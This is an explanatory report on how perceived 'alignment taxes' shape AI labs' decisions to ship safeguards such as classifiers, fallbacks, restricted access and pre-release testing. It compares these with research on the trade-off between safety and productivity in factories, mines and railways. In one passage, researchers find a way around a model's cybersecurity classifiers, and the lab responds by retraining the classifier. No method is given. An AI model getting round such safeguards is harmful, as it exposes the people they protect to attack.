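# How perceived safety-performance trade-offs shape AI labs' decisions to ship safeguards

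## What does a lab give up when it ships a safeguard?

AI labs are companies that build large AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. With each new model, a lab has to decide what to do about the harm it might cause. A user could ask for help breaking into a computer network, or the model could flatter someone who needs blunt advice. A safeguard is any measure a lab takes to make such harm less likely. Most safeguards have drawbacks. The model may get worse at some task, engineers may spend months on the work, the launch may slip, or customers may complain. Researchers can partly measure these drawbacks, but the people who approve a release act on how large they believe the drawbacks are, and they may overestimate or underestimate them.

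### The kinds of safeguard

A lab builds a language model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of text. In post-training, the lab turns the model into an assistant, mostly by showing it good answers and rewarding the answers that people prefer. The lab then tests the model and releases it. Labs add safeguards at different stages, and the stage affects how hard it is to reverse the decision later.

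Safety training changes the model's own behaviour, for example by teaching it to refuse to help with an attack. Labs do most of it in post-training, but it can start in pretraining. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) added invented documents about well-behaved AI systems to the pretraining text, at about 1% of the total, and the resulting models chose harmful actions less often. Each full training run took about 20,000 hours of computing on a high-end chip, so a lab that comes to the idea late will not want to start over. It may not have to, because most of the benefit appeared even when the researchers added the documents only in the last tenth of pretraining.

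A classifier is a separate, smaller AI system that checks requests and answers while people use the model, and blocks the ones that look dangerous. Because it sits outside the model, a lab can tighten, loosen or replace it after launch. The lab must also decide how strict to make it. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes that decision for Claude Fable 5, which the company released to the public in June 2026. Anthropic deliberately set the classifiers to catch some cybersecurity requests that were probably harmless, because a wide "safety margin" lets fewer harmful requests through. The company expected many false positives, which are harmless requests that a safeguard blocks or diverts. When Amazon researchers found a way around the safeguards, Anthropic trained a stricter classifier within weeks and accepted that it would interrupt more routine coding work.

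With a fallback, the lab passes the flagged request to a less capable model, in this case Claude Opus 4.8, so the user gets a weaker answer instead of none.

Restricted access limits who may use a model at all. Anthropic also released the model underlying Fable 5 as Claude Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, but only to a small number of trusted organisations for defensive security work. A lab usually decides who gets access close to release and can add more users later.

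Pre-release testing differs from the other safeguards because it leaves the model unchanged. The lab or outside testers try to find out what the model can do and whether its other safeguards hold, and the results determine what else the lab needs to add. Several labs have written safety frameworks that set out in advance which results call for which measures. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model that reaches "High" dangerous capability needs sufficient safeguards before deployment. One that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development, whether or not the company plans to release it. In May 2026, when OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet new legal requirements, it still described the *Preparedness Framework* as the foundation of its approach.

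### Adopt, weaken, delay or skip

A lab has four choices for any one safeguard: adopt it as designed, weaken it, delay the release until the safeguard is ready, or release without it. Weakening a safeguard could mean setting a classifier to flag less, covering fewer topics or cutting a test short.

Real decisions tend to mix these. Anthropic at first judged no existing safeguards sufficient for a public release of a Mythos-class model and gave access to a handful of organisations. Less than three months later, it launched a public version with safeguards, as Axios reported in *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Anthropic thus delayed the public release and then adopted safeguards, while the chosen organisations hardly had to wait.

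Image generators offer an early example of developers skipping safeguards. Jan Leike, then an alignment researcher at OpenAI, recalls in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* that OpenAI launched its DALL·E 2 models with cautious restrictions that hindered some legitimate uses. The makers of Stable Diffusion and Midjourney left out some of these restrictions, and more people adopted their products. Leike notes that the products also differed in other ways, so the restrictions may not explain the difference in adoption.

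### The alignment tax

Researchers use the term "alignment tax", or "safety tax", for what a lab gives up by making an AI system safe rather than building an otherwise similar system without the safety work. "Alignment" here means getting an AI system to do what people intend.

The idea of an alignment tax goes back to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher who was among the first to warn about advanced AI. Paul Christiano, a computer scientist who works on alignment, popularised the term, according to *Pop culture alignment research and taxes*. Wiktionary's *alignment tax* traces the phrase to a talk Christiano gave in 2019 at EA Global, an effective altruism conference. Christiano credited Yudkowsky and described a possible tension between an AI that is robustly trying to do what its user wants and an AI that is competent. The tax was the gap between the two, the "cost that I incur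 if I insist on alignment".

The term "alignment tax" used to have a narrower meaning. In the diagram that Christiano shared in *AI alignment landscape* (2019), the tax applied only to getting an AI to try to do the right thing. Making the AI competent and helping society cope with its effects were separate branches. The term now also covers classifiers and restricted access, which have little to do with what a model is trying to do but present a lab with the same kind of question.

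Christiano saw two ways to respond to the tax. One is to be willing to pay it. The EA Forum, effective altruism's discussion site, includes in this approach both persuading individual developers to pay and arranging for groups of them to pay together. The other is to reduce the tax through research, either by advancing kinds of algorithm that are easier to align or by making existing algorithms easier to align. Correcting an exaggerated estimate of the tax doesn't fit neatly into either approach. It doesn't change the tax itself, but it may lead a lab to pay a tax it would otherwise have thought too high.

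The wiki of LessWrong, a forum that hosted much of the early debate about AI risk, describes the two extremes of the alignment tax. With no tax, an aligned system performs as well as an unaligned one, so nobody has a reason to ship the unaligned version. At the maximum tax, aligning the system makes it useless, so developers must choose between an unsafe system and none. The wiki warns that the word "tax" misleads people into thinking only of money, when the term also covers developers' time and lost performance.

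Many technical papers use a much thinner definition. In *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) the tax is a subtraction:

tax = test score before safety training − test score after safety training

If a model's score on a set of general tests drops from 80 to 77 after safety training, the tax is 3 points. If the score rises to 82, the tax is −2, meaning that performance improved. The formula is easy to apply, and its results are easy to compare across models, but it leaves out salaries, computing costs and the time the work takes.

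### Leike's three taxes

Leike's essay puts those back in by splitting the tax into three.

The performance tax is the drop in a model's results on some tasks when a lab adds a safeguard. OpenAI saw this in 2022 with InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions. It did worse than GPT-3 on some standard tests of question answering and translation, and OpenAI recovered most of the loss by mixing pretraining text into the later training.

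The development tax covers staff, computing and data. Leike's rough guess for InstructGPT was 5 to 20% of GPT-3's development cost. Most of that did not depend on model size, so the same work on a model ten times larger would have taken a much smaller share of the budget.

The delay tax, which Leike calls the time-to-deployment tax, is the time between having a trained model and having one safe enough to release. In that time, a lab has to collect prompts and example answers, train the model on them, collect people's comparisons of its answers, train it again, and evaluate it, in that order. For GPT-3 this took OpenAI about nine months. Once the company could reuse its code and data, it could get a fairly good model in three months. Leike did not expect the process to stay that short, because models whose work is too hard for people to judge will need new training methods.

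Even a lab with no rivals may hesitate to ship a safeguard. The safeguard can weaken the model and make it worth less to customers, cost a lot of money, or delay release and lose revenue from people who would have paid for the unaligned version. Competition between labs adds to the pressure to go without it.

In August 2026, OpenAI tightened security and monitoring inside its own research operation after a security incident and early signs that its upcoming Astra model might reach the "Critical" level for hacking. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports substantial engineering work and a two-week pause in one type of training for its latest models, with the largest planned run still on hold. Monitoring alone used roughly 20% as much computing as the work being monitored. The engineering and monitoring are development tax and the pause is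 delay tax, but none of these measures made the finished model worse at anything.

Before Leike, Daniel Kokotajlo (2020) drew a similar three-way distinction in *Three kinds of competitiveness*, asking whether a safe system can match its rivals on performance, cost and date. He argues that the importance of each depends on the race. If the first system past some threshold takes everything, a project that is twice as capable and half the price but 100 days late still loses. In a slow race, the date hardly matters, and performance and cost decide the outcome.

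### Turning lost performance into extra computing

Lost test points are hard to weigh against money, so Leike proposes converting them into extra computing. Suppose a model scores Z on a task before the safety work and lower afterwards. If the safer model needs T% more computing when it answers to score Z again, the tax is T%.

One way to use the extra computing is best-of-n, in which the model produces n answers to the same question and the system keeps the best. If the safer model always needs best-of-2 to match the original model's performance, it does two runs instead of one. This doubles the computing, so the tax is 100%.

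In Leike's second example, the safer model needs best-of-4 on only 10% of tasks. The tax is 30%, not the 40% he gets by multiplying 4 by 10%. On 100 tasks, the old model makes 100 attempts. The safer model makes one attempt on each of 90 tasks and four on each of the other 10, for a total of 130. Leike counts all four attempts on those 10 tasks as extra, but the old model would have made one of them anyway. In general, using best-of-n on a share p of tasks increases computing by p × (n − 1). This formula gives 100% for best-of-2 on every task, which matches Leike's first example.

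The conversion leaves out the work of picking the best answer. It also assumes that more computing can recover the lost performance. That is reasonable for a model that has become slightly worse at translation, but much less so for a classifier that blocks a harmless request, because running the model four times does not help if the classifier stops all four answers. For that request the tax is at LessWrong's maximum, even if the average over all requests looks small.

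How large a tax a lab will accept also depends on what the tax is a percentage of. Leike thinks a 10% performance tax might already be prohibitive for a product in a competitive market, because customers can easily switch suppliers. But he also imagines using AI systems to do the alignment research for a new model, at a cost of 1% of that model's development budget before any tax. A 1,000% tax would raise this to 11%, which a lab might well accept.

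### From true cost to perceived cost

This section has so far described what a lab actually gives up when it ships a safeguard, or what researchers can measure of it. The lab's decision also depends on the reported loss, which is what the people in charge hear about through benchmarks, user tests, complaints or staff, and on the perceived loss, which is what those people end up believing the lab gives up.

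Suppose a restaurant owner is deciding whether to make the cooks wear cut-resistant gloves. The true cost is the gloves' effect on the kitchen's work over the years. The owner times one cook on the first morning and finds a 10% loss. This measured cost is inaccurate because it leaves out both the speed cooks regain with practice and the price of replacement gloves. The head chef doesn't mention the timing and passes on the complaints of the two loudest cooks, which become the reported cost. The owner, who once had a very clumsy pair of gloves, hears the complaints and concludes that gloves halve the kitchen's output.

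A lab can underestimate or overestimate what it gives up for a safeguard. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) underestimates the burden of correcting a model's failures because it counts only the computing spent on training. It leaves out the work of finding the failures, as well as evaluation, which took 45 to 71% of the chip time for all but the smallest models. A lab can also blame safety training for a weakness the model already had. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026) points out that a model may do badly in a language because it was always weak there, and that only a comparison with the same model before safety training can separate the two causes. Even a careful measurement may not settle the matter, since *Pop culture alignment research and taxes* observes that what was actually given up becomes clear only in retrospect, if at all.

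Executives often rely on second-hand reports when they decide whether to ship a safeguard, and those reports are skewed toward its drawbacks. When a classifier blocks a programmer's harmless request, the programmer knows at once and may complain. Someone whose network escaped an attack because of that classifier will probably never find out, and so can't report the benefit. At OpenAI, for example, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, and the company's leadership approves or rejects them under the oversight of a board committee.

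Perception can be wrong even when the report is accurate. An OpenAI executive who saw users flock to Stable Diffusion and Midjourney could easily have blamed the whole difference on DALL·E 2's restrictions, the inference Leike warns against. Car makers and drivers went through something similar when governments first required seat belts, which were very unpopular at the time.

Tice and colleagues expect developers to adopt safety techniques more readily when the safety tax is low, and they count both lost capability and added complexity as part of that tax. The hypothesis to test here is that labs adopt safeguards more readily when the reported tax is low. The two hypotheses predict the same decisions when reports are accurate, but different ones when a safeguard with a low tax is reported to have a high one, or the reverse.

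## Do safety practices raise or lower productivity in other industries?

Factories, mines and warehouses have decades of records on both injuries and business results, so researchers can use them to check whether safety hurts those results. They have come to opposite conclusions. Mark Pagell, a management researcher at University College Dublin, has led well-known studies on both sides.

People disagree partly because they mean different things by productivity. Studies look at output per worker, but also at product quality, sales, market value and whether the firm stays in business, and safety may affect these differently.

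### Plants that manage safety and output together

Many safety professionals think safety and productivity don't conflict. Michaels (2024), who ran the US workplace safety regulator, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), for more than seven years, calls worker safety and operational excellence "inseparable" in *How Workplace Safety Improves Performance*. His main example is the aluminium company Alcoa. When Paul O'Neill became its chief executive in 1987, he told managers to aim for zero injuries. To get there, they had to understand and tightly control how the plants made metal, which also cut costs and improved quality. Six years later, revenues had tripled. But Alcoa is one company with an unusually able chief executive, and we can't tell from its success how much of the gain came from safety.

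Pagell and his colleagues looked for the same pattern across many plants in Ontario. *Managing Safety and Operations* (Robson, Tompa and colleagues, 2016) describes two rounds of this research. In the first, the team studied ten workplaces with 80 to 900 employees each. They interviewed managers, asked workers how seriously the site took safety, and compared each site's injury claims with the average for its sector. Four sites did well on both safety and operations. The other six did worse, and their managers put short-term priorities ahead of both safety and longer-term operational results.

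The four strong sites had what the researchers call a joint management system, a set of formal routines for planning, measuring and improving safety and production together. Engineers considered safety whenever they designed or redesigned a production process. Managers discussed safety and output in the same communications. Production managers were responsible for safety in their own areas, and the firm considered this when assessing or promoting them. At the weaker sites, safety was a separate programme that achieved little, and production managers reacted to problems as they came up.

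Designing safety into a machine from the start can reduce output less than adding it later, even when the protection is the same. If a safety officer bolts a guard onto a finished machine, the operator may have to take it off every time the machine jams. An engineer who has to think about injuries from the start can design a machine that jams less, or one that the operator can clear from outside the guard.

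The team contacted 1,107 manufacturers with at least 100 workers for the second round, and 198 took part. An operations manager and a safety manager at each firm separately described its routines. The operations manager also rated the firm against its competitors on cost, quality, delivery and flexibility. Injury figures came from workers' compensation insurance claims. Both managers reported strong routines at 95 firms, and neither did at 35. Those 35 firms scored worse than the 95 on delivery (by 0.66 on a standardised scale), quality (0.43) and, less certainly, flexibility (0.36), and they had more injury claims. The two groups did not differ significantly on cost.

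Pagell, Klassen and colleagues (2015), in *Are safety and operational effectiveness contradictory requirements*, used the same 198 firms to argue that safety and output do not inherently conflict in production. They argued that the conflict arises when a firm manages the two in "separate and unequal silos", and goes away when staff coordinate them through shared routines. In MIT Sloan Management Review's *Getting Workplace Safety Right*, Pagell and two co-authors call the trade-off "false", although people in most of the workplaces they had studied felt they needed to break rules to get the work done.

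This evidence is too weak to justify the word "false". Fewer than one in five of the firms the team approached took part, and those may have been unusually well managed. The survey also covered only one point in time, so it can't show whether good routines caused the good results or whether good managers were responsible for both.

Another problem with the operational scores is that the same operations managers described the routines and graded the results. Quality and delivery scores were about as poor where only the safety manager reported strong routines as where neither manager did, but where only the operations manager reported them, the scores were about as good as where both did. Perhaps the routines help production only when production staff really use them, or perhaps a satisfied operations manager gives high marks to everything. The injury claims don't have this weakness, since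 they came from insurance files, but they don't measure output. Even on the managers' own ratings, joint management did not make a plant noticeably cheaper to run.

### What happened after random inspections

Good managers may make a workplace both safer and more productive, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of safety practices. Random inspections avoid this problem. Between 1996 and 2006 California's state regulator, Cal/OSHA, randomly chose some workplaces in dangerous industries for inspection. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of them with 409 similar workplaces that Cal/OSHA had not chosen. Injuries fell by 9.4% relative to the comparison group (95% confidence interval 2.1% to 17.7%), and the cost of injuries fell by 26%. The researchers found no evidence that inspections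 harmed employment, sales, credit ratings or survival.

Levine (2012), in testimony to Congress under the same title, gave the ranges of effects consistent with the data. The best estimate for sales was a 0.2% rise, but the true effect could have been anything from an 8.4% fall to an 8.8% rise. The study could therefore have missed a 5% loss of sales, which a company would certainly notice. The range for employment was narrower, from a 0.5% fall to a 5.8% rise.

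The comparison was also less random than it looks. A US Department of Labor review rated the study's causal evidence as "moderate". The researchers did not know the full list from which Cal/OSHA had drawn its names, so they had to assemble their own comparison group, which could have included firms that Cal/OSHA picked but never visited.

A larger test followed at the federal level. OSHA's Site-Specific Targeting programme sent inspectors to workplaces with high injury rates, and when a local office could not visit every workplace on its list, software picked which ones to inspect at random. The same three researchers studied 13,251 of these workplaces. Arnold Ventures, which funded the work, reports that being picked reduced serious injuries by 3% over the inspection year and the next three, though the reduction was just short of statistical significance at the usual threshold (p = 0.07).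 Sales, employment and business survival did not change significantly.

The 3% understates the effect of an inspection, because inspectors never reached some of the workplaces on their list and later visited some that the software had not selected. The published paper, *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023), estimates that an actual inspection led to 2.4 fewer serious injuries over five years, a 9% reduction. The paper has no results for sales or jobs. Johnson and colleagues say in the appendix that they had planned to include business outcomes but decided against it, so the federal finding on business costs relies on their earlier report to the funder.

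The Department of Labor's *Evaluation of the Occupational Safety and Health Administration's Site-Specific Targeting Program* (2016) found even less, with no statistically significant effect on injuries or on compliance with the rules. This may help explain the lack of business losses, since inspections could hardly have cost workplaces much if many of them changed little afterward.

Even a perfect inspection study would measure only the cost of somewhat better compliance. Levine told Congress that his method leaves out the costs and benefits of rules that firms follow whether or not they are inspected.

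### Oregon firms with injuries lasted longer

*The Tension Between Worker Safety and Organization Survival* (Pagell, Parkinson and colleagues, 2020) is the best-known evidence for a real trade-off. It followed more than 100,000 organisations in Oregon over 25 years. Those that provided a safe workplace had significantly lower odds of survival and did not last as long.

Fisher College of Business' *Worker safety negatively relates to organizational survival, study finds* reports that organisations with disabling claims survived up to 56% longer than those without. A disabling claim is an insurance claim by a worker who missed at least three days of work or was likely to have a permanent disability. The study treated these claims as the sign of an unsafe workplace. Firms find such injuries harder to hide than small ones, so careful record-keeping was less likely to make a firm look dangerous.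 An organisation counted as surviving if it kept operating, even under a new owner.

John Gray, a co-author at Ohio State University, said that most of the team had expected the opposite. They thought a safe workplace would attract and keep good workers, which would help the firm survive longer.

The pattern depended on a firm's size and age. Among firms with more than 100 employees, those with claims were more likely to survive than those without, unless claims exceeded about $9 million in a single quarter, which almost never happens. Firms with fewer than 30 employees gained little or nothing from having claims. High claim costs were more likely to threaten the survival of young, small or fast-growing firms. Rosbach points out in *Older, larger companies benefit from not investing in worker safety, study finds* that the companies best equipped to provide safety had the least financial reason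 to do it.

The data could not show why. One possible explanation is slack, meaning spare time and staff. In a press release from the journal's publisher, INFORMS (*New Research Suggests Safe Work Protocols Can Increase the Likelihood the Business will Fail*), co-author Anthony Veltri says cutting slack raises productivity and also makes accidents more likely.

An obvious objection to the 56% is that a firm that lasts longer has more years in which somebody can have an accident. Suppose 1,000 firms last 5 years and 1,000 last 20, and each has a 5% chance of a claim in any year. About 23% of the short-lived firms will have at least one claim, against 64% of the long-lived ones. Firms with a claim will then have lasted about 16 years on average, and firms without one just under 10. The firms with claims lasted 65% longer, even though claims have no effect on survival in this example.

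Researchers can avoid this trap by taking firms that are still operating in a given quarter and checking which close next. Pagell and colleagues used quarterly claims, which suggests they did something similar. They also adjusted for industry, growth, staff turnover, output per worker and calendar time, though some of these adjustments relied on stand-in measures. The trap therefore probably doesn't explain the whole result. Still, "up to 56%" is the largest gap they found, and a typical firm's advantage would be smaller.

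A harder objection is that strong demand may cause both the injuries and the survival. A firm with many orders runs its machines longer and hurries its staff, and it is also unlikely to go bankrupt. The adjustment for growth should account for part of this, but probably not all of it.

### Busy mines and profit forecasts

The effect of good business conditions on safety is easier to isolate in mining, because no single mine can set the world price of its metal. Charles, Johnson and colleagues (2025), in *Demand Conditions and Worker Safety*, matched three decades of prices for 16 metal commodities with the records of US mines. When the price of a mine's metal rose by 1%, its working hours rose by 0.33% in the next quarter. Injuries and illnesses per full-time worker rose by 0.15%, and violations of safety rules rose by 0.13%.

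They explain this with a simple model. A firm chooses its output q and its safety equipment E to make the following as large as possible:

p × q − κ × A − R × E

Here p is the price of the product, A the number of accidents, κ (kappa) the cost of each accident to the firm, and R the cost of renting or financing a unit of equipment. Accidents rise with output and fall with equipment and training, but workers produce nothing while they train. A higher price can increase accidents, because the firm wants to produce more and loses more revenue for every hour of training. It can also reduce them, because the firm can borrow more easily to buy equipment. In the mines, the first effect was larger, so accidents rose when the price did.

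Charles and colleagues also isolated the effect of money by looking at mines whose parent companies owned other mines producing different metals. When the price of one of those other metals rose, injury rates fell at the mines that didn't produce it. Their parent companies had more cash to share out, but these mines had no new reason to speed up production.

This weakens the Oregon result as evidence that unsafe firms survive by saving money on safety, since high demand could produce the same pattern. But it doesn't support the view that there is no trade-off, because mines broke more safety rules when lost output became more expensive.

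Financial targets seem to have a similar effect. Caskey and Ozel (2017), in *Earnings expectations and employee safety*, compared US companies that met or just beat analysts' profit forecasts with companies that missed them or beat them comfortably. Companies that only just reach a forecast have often strained to do so. In the raw figures reported by OHS Insider, a trade publication, about one worker in 24 was injured at these companies, compared with one in 27 at the others, a difference of roughly 12%. The companies that met or just beat forecasts had also cut discretionary spending, which can include training and supervision, and had worked their staff harder. The study is correlational, but this combination is what one would expect if managers were trying to raise profits slightly before the quarter ended.

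It is less clear whether those managers knowingly compromised safety. In CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (2017), Caskey and Ozel write that managers may lose sight of safety because the forecast is immediate and vivid, while the costs of injuries are delayed and hard to see. But in EHS Today's *Are Injuries Still the ‘Cost of Doing Business’ at Some Companies?*, Ozel says that managers sometimes "might decide to risk injuries" for the sake of investors. The data fit both accounts. Better figures on the cost of injuries might change the decisions of managers who overlooked it, but probably not of those who weighed the risk and accepted it.

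Attention from investors doesn't in itself make workplaces less safe. *Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?* found lower injury rates at firms that more analysts follow, and managers at those firms were more likely to discuss safety on earnings calls.

### Why the studies disagree

The simplest explanation for the differing results of Pagell's two projects is that they studied different kinds of firms. The Ontario work picked out plants with joint routines, while the Oregon work averaged over more than 100,000 organisations, most of which presumably had no such routines. The Oregon team accepted that some businesses are both safe and competitive, but concluded that they are not the norm.

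Cohn and Wardlaw (2016), in *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, offer one reason more firms don't adopt joint routines, even if the routines pay off. Safety spending pays back slowly and its benefits are hard to prove to investors, so a company short of cash may turn down even a profitable safety investment. Cohn and Wardlaw found that a company with a debt ratio one standard deviation higher had about 5.6% more injuries the following year.

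In Oregon, firms with injuries lasted longer, but Cohn and Wardlaw found that a firm's value falls by 6.1% for each standard-deviation increase in its injury rate. Both can be true because a firm can survive for decades and still be worth less than it would have been with fewer injuries.

The effect on productivity also depends on the level of safety. An inspector at a dangerous plant may find a missing guard or a blocked exit that costs little to fix. The Oregon comparison was with firms that had no disabling claims, and preventing the last few accidents may cost far more than preventing the first few. Rosbach reports that firms are correct when they calculate that preventing all harm to workers costs them more than allowing some.

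They are correct partly because they don't pay for all of the harm. On Levine's very rough estimates, a random inspection saves society about $230,000 over five years in medical costs and lost production and earnings, but reduces workers' compensation costs at the average firm by only about $33,000. Levine then adds savings on things like downtime and training replacements, bringing the total for employers and their insurers to between $98,000 and $197,000. These added savings are based on a survey in which executives guessed that each dollar of direct injury costs brings $2 to $5 of indirect costs. Most of the employer's estimated saving is therefore based on executives' perceptions and wasn't measured in the study.

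Penalties do little to close the gap. After a gas leak killed four workers at a DuPont plant in Texas, OSHA fined the company $273,000, which Michaels describes as high for OSHA but not for DuPont. Inspections are also rare. Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2024) say in *Making Workplaces Safer Through Machine Learning* that OSHA and its state partners inspect fewer than 1% of the workplaces they oversee.

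Safety practices probably lower productivity somewhat at the average firm, especially when demand is high or a target is close. Better management can reduce this loss and may eliminate it at some plants. The claim that safety practices always raise productivity has much weaker support.

### What carries over to AI labs

The lesson about design seems to apply best to AI labs. A lab that plans for safety while building a model has more options than one whose safety team receives a finished model a few weeks before launch. For example, a lab has to add Tice and colleagues' invented documents about well-behaved AI during pretraining. The Ontario research would suggest making the people who train the model responsible for its safety too, so that they look for cheaper ways to provide it.

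The mining results give reason to doubt that richer labs will be safer. Extra money made mines safer only when it came without a reason to hurry. In a boom, a month of an engineer's time or a block of chips is worth more to a lab, so the same safeguard means giving up more. A launch date could also affect managers much as a profit forecast does, because the date is near and certain while the harm is distant and uncertain.

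Labs can also repeat other industries' mistakes in measuring safety. On the day the Deepwater Horizon oil rig exploded in 2010, BP executives were on board to present an award for its low injury rate. Michaels uses the story to warn that injury rates give no information about the risk of catastrophe. He adds that bonuses for low injury rates give managers a reason to discourage reporting. By the same logic, a lab could see minor failures in its models steadily decline and learn very little about the chance of a disaster.

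The comparison is weak where safeguards change the product. Safety practices at an aluminium plant don't change the aluminium, but a strict classifier changes the model, and customers notice. The factory studies are therefore relevant to the development and delay taxes, but hardly at all to the performance tax. They apply best when a lab protects its own operations, as OpenAI did when it began monitoring its internal research more closely.

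The Oregon findings on size are also hard to apply to AI labs. The leading labs have far more than 100 employees, like the firms that did well despite injuries, but they are also young and growing fast, like the firms that high claims were more likely to put out of business. This research also depends on injuries being common. With one worker in 24 injured, a few hundred firms can be enough to show an effect, but nobody can estimate the rate of AI catastrophes from past cases.

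The largest difference between other industries and AI labs is who gets hurt. A factory accident usually injures someone the firm has trained and needs back at work. The firm loses that person's output, may pay more for insurance, and may have to offer higher wages to fill a dangerous job. In the mining model, these losses make up κ, the part of the harm that falls on the firm. If someone uses an AI model to break into the network of a hospital that was never the lab's customer, κ could be close to zero.

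Airlines and manufacturers are a closer match to AI labs because their accidents can hurt people outside the firm. Cohn and Wardlaw cite earlier research in which airlines with lower profit margins had more serious accidents and companies with more debt were more likely to recall products. But passengers can switch to another airline, while people who have no dealings with an AI lab can't pressure it by threatening to take their business elsewhere.

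Caskey and Ozel's results suggest that κ can change. The link between profit targets and injuries was weaker in highly unionised industries, in states where injuries raised employers' insurance costs more, and at companies that depended on government contracts, which a bad safety record can put at risk. In each case, people outside management made the firm bear more of the consequences of injuries. People harmed by an AI model have no union at the lab and no claim on its workers' compensation, so such pressure has to come from courts, insurers, governments or large customers.

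## How do workers, managers and AI developers perceive the conflict?

How people behave at work depends on what they believe safety rules do to their job, as well as on measured productivity. Many of the people Pagell studied felt a trade-off between safety and performance, although he called it false. Psychologists have measured such beliefs with questionnaires for decades. More recently, researchers have interviewed executives and AI developers about the same conflict.

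### What the questionnaires ask

Safety climate is the shared view in a workplace of how much safety really counts against other goals. Workers form this view mostly from what happens when a job is running late, and less from posters saying that safety comes first. Researchers usually measure it by asking each worker separately and averaging the answers over a team or a whole company. *Multilevel Job Demands and Resources* cites earlier work in which shared climate was more closely related to individual workers' safety than their own perceptions were.

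Work-safety tension is a worker's belief that following safety rules gets in the way of doing the job. *Relationships Between Psychological Safety Climate Facets and Safety Behavior* (Morrow, McGonagle and colleagues, 2009) treats it as one of three parts of safety climate, along with whether supervisors value safety and whether coworkers do. Workers rate their agreement with statements on a five-point scale. One statement about supervisors is "Our management acts quickly to correct safety issues." For tension, workers rate how much they agree that their duties "often interfere with my ability to act as safely as I would like".

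*The perceived compatibility of safety and production expectations in hazardous occupations* (McLain and Jarrell, 2007) instead frames the issue as how compatible workers think the two expectations are, so high tension means low perceived compatibility.

The questionnaire measures how much workers think a safety rule slows them down. Nobody times the job with and without the rule. A worker who reports high tension may have a badly designed job in which the safe method really is slow, or may overestimate how slow it is, and the answer looks the same in both cases.

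### The railway mechanics

Morrow's team surveyed mechanics who repaired rail cars and diesel locomotives for a large North American railroad. These mechanics regularly work under rail cars suspended inches above their heads, and a badly placed jack can bring down more than a hundred tons. The team approached 635 mechanics, and 421 completed the questionnaire. Most had been with the railroad for over 20 years. They answered the questions on safety climate and reported how often they did six unsafe things, such as working without fall protection where they could fall.

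Work-safety tension had by far the strongest link to unsafe behaviour. The researchers had expected the view of management to matter most, because it is the part of safety climate that other studies measure most often.

This result comes from dominance analysis, which predicts the behaviour from every possible combination of the three beliefs. A belief's score is the average amount by which adding it improves the prediction.

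*Unpacking the Relationship Between Safety Climate and Safety Behavior* (Morrow, McGonagle and colleagues, 2010) compares how well three beliefs held by workers predict reported unsafe behaviour. Perceived tension between work and safety explained 16% of the differences between workers when used alone, and 11% beyond what the other two beliefs explained. Workers' view of management explained 6% alone and 2% beyond the others, while their view of coworkers explained 4% alone and nothing beyond the others.

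Together the three beliefs explained 18% of the differences between workers in unsafe behaviour. Tension accounted for 73% of that 18%, or about 13% of all the differences, which is a lot for a single belief. The other 82% came from factors the survey didn't capture.

Morrow and colleagues offer two explanations for why tension between safety and the job mattered more than workers' view of management. When managers talk about safety but the job leaves no room for it, workers may decide the talk is insincere. Or workers may believe their managers mean well but don't understand what the work requires. If the second explanation is right, another speech about safety would probably achieve little. The researchers recommend asking workers which rules clash with the job and then changing the job.

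A later study led by McGonagle looked at how people treat one another at work, in samples of 421 and 964 employees. According to the review *Advancing Workplace Civility*, norms of respectful treatment were indirectly linked to unsafe behaviour and injuries, partly through work-safety tension. Perhaps people find it easier to say that a rule doesn't work when they expect a polite answer.

### Does the belief come before the behaviour?

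A mechanic who has skipped the jack check for years out of habit may well say yes if a researcher asks whether safety gets in the way of his job, because that is a respectable reason for skipping it. His behaviour would have produced his belief, but a one-time survey can't distinguish him from a mechanic who skips the check because he believes there is no time for it.

In *Negative safety events as correlates of work-safety tension*, Stride, Turner and colleagues (2013) surveyed 316 front-line supervisors at a British rail maintenance company. They used the supervisors' experiences to predict their beliefs, the reverse of what Morrow's team did. They divided tension into the feeling that production conflicts with following the safety rules and the feeling that it conflicts with doing more than the rules require, such as suggesting a safer method. Supervisors who had been injured more often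 felt more of the first conflict, while those who had more often seen other people work unsafely felt more of the second.

The paper's explanation is that an injury, or the sight of a colleague cutting corners, signals what the company really puts first. This is plausible, but the data have the same weakness as Morrow's. A depot that is always short of staff would have more injuries and also more supervisors who correctly say that production conflicts with safety.

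Another problem is that both studies rely entirely on self-reports. Someone who is fed up with their employer might answer every question gloomily, which alone would make tension and unsafe behaviour appear related. Morrow's team checked for this. If mood had driven the answers, all the attitudes in their survey should have been closely correlated, but the correlations ranged from 0.02 to 0.65. They also cite studies that followed workers over time and supported their view that climate affects behaviour. So the belief probably has some effect on behaviour, though a single survey can't show how much.

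### Supervisors turn policy into practice

The best evidence that these perceptions matter comes from direct observation of workplaces. In *A Multilevel Model of Safety Climate*, Zohar and Luria (2005) surveyed 3,952 production workers in 401 work groups at 36 factories. One questionnaire covered top management, such as whether it considers safety when setting production speed. The other covered the worker's direct supervisor, such as whether the supervisor "refuses to ignore safety rules when work falls behind schedule". Over the next three months, observers visited each group seven times at random and recorded how much of what they saw was safe, which averaged 66%.

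In Zohar and Luria's study, groups worked more safely in factories where top management seemed to care about safety. But this link disappeared once the researchers accounted for what workers thought of their own supervisor, so top management appeared to influence behaviour only through supervisors. Zohar and Luria's explanation is that a supervisor praises or criticises people every day, while a pay rise or promotion from the company comes late and may not come at all.

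Supervisors have this influence because written procedures never cover every situation. Even when a company has an excellent rule, a supervisor can tell the group to ignore it whenever production falls behind. If that happens often enough, workers conclude that speed comes first.

Supervisors also use their discretion to be stricter about safety, and in this study they did so more often. Of the groups whose safety climate was far from their company's, 84% had a better one. The researchers suspect that senior managers tolerate a supervisor who is stricter than the policy, as long as it doesn't cost too much, but not one who is laxer. Supervisors had less discretion in factories with detailed procedures and clear management priorities, and the groups there were more alike.

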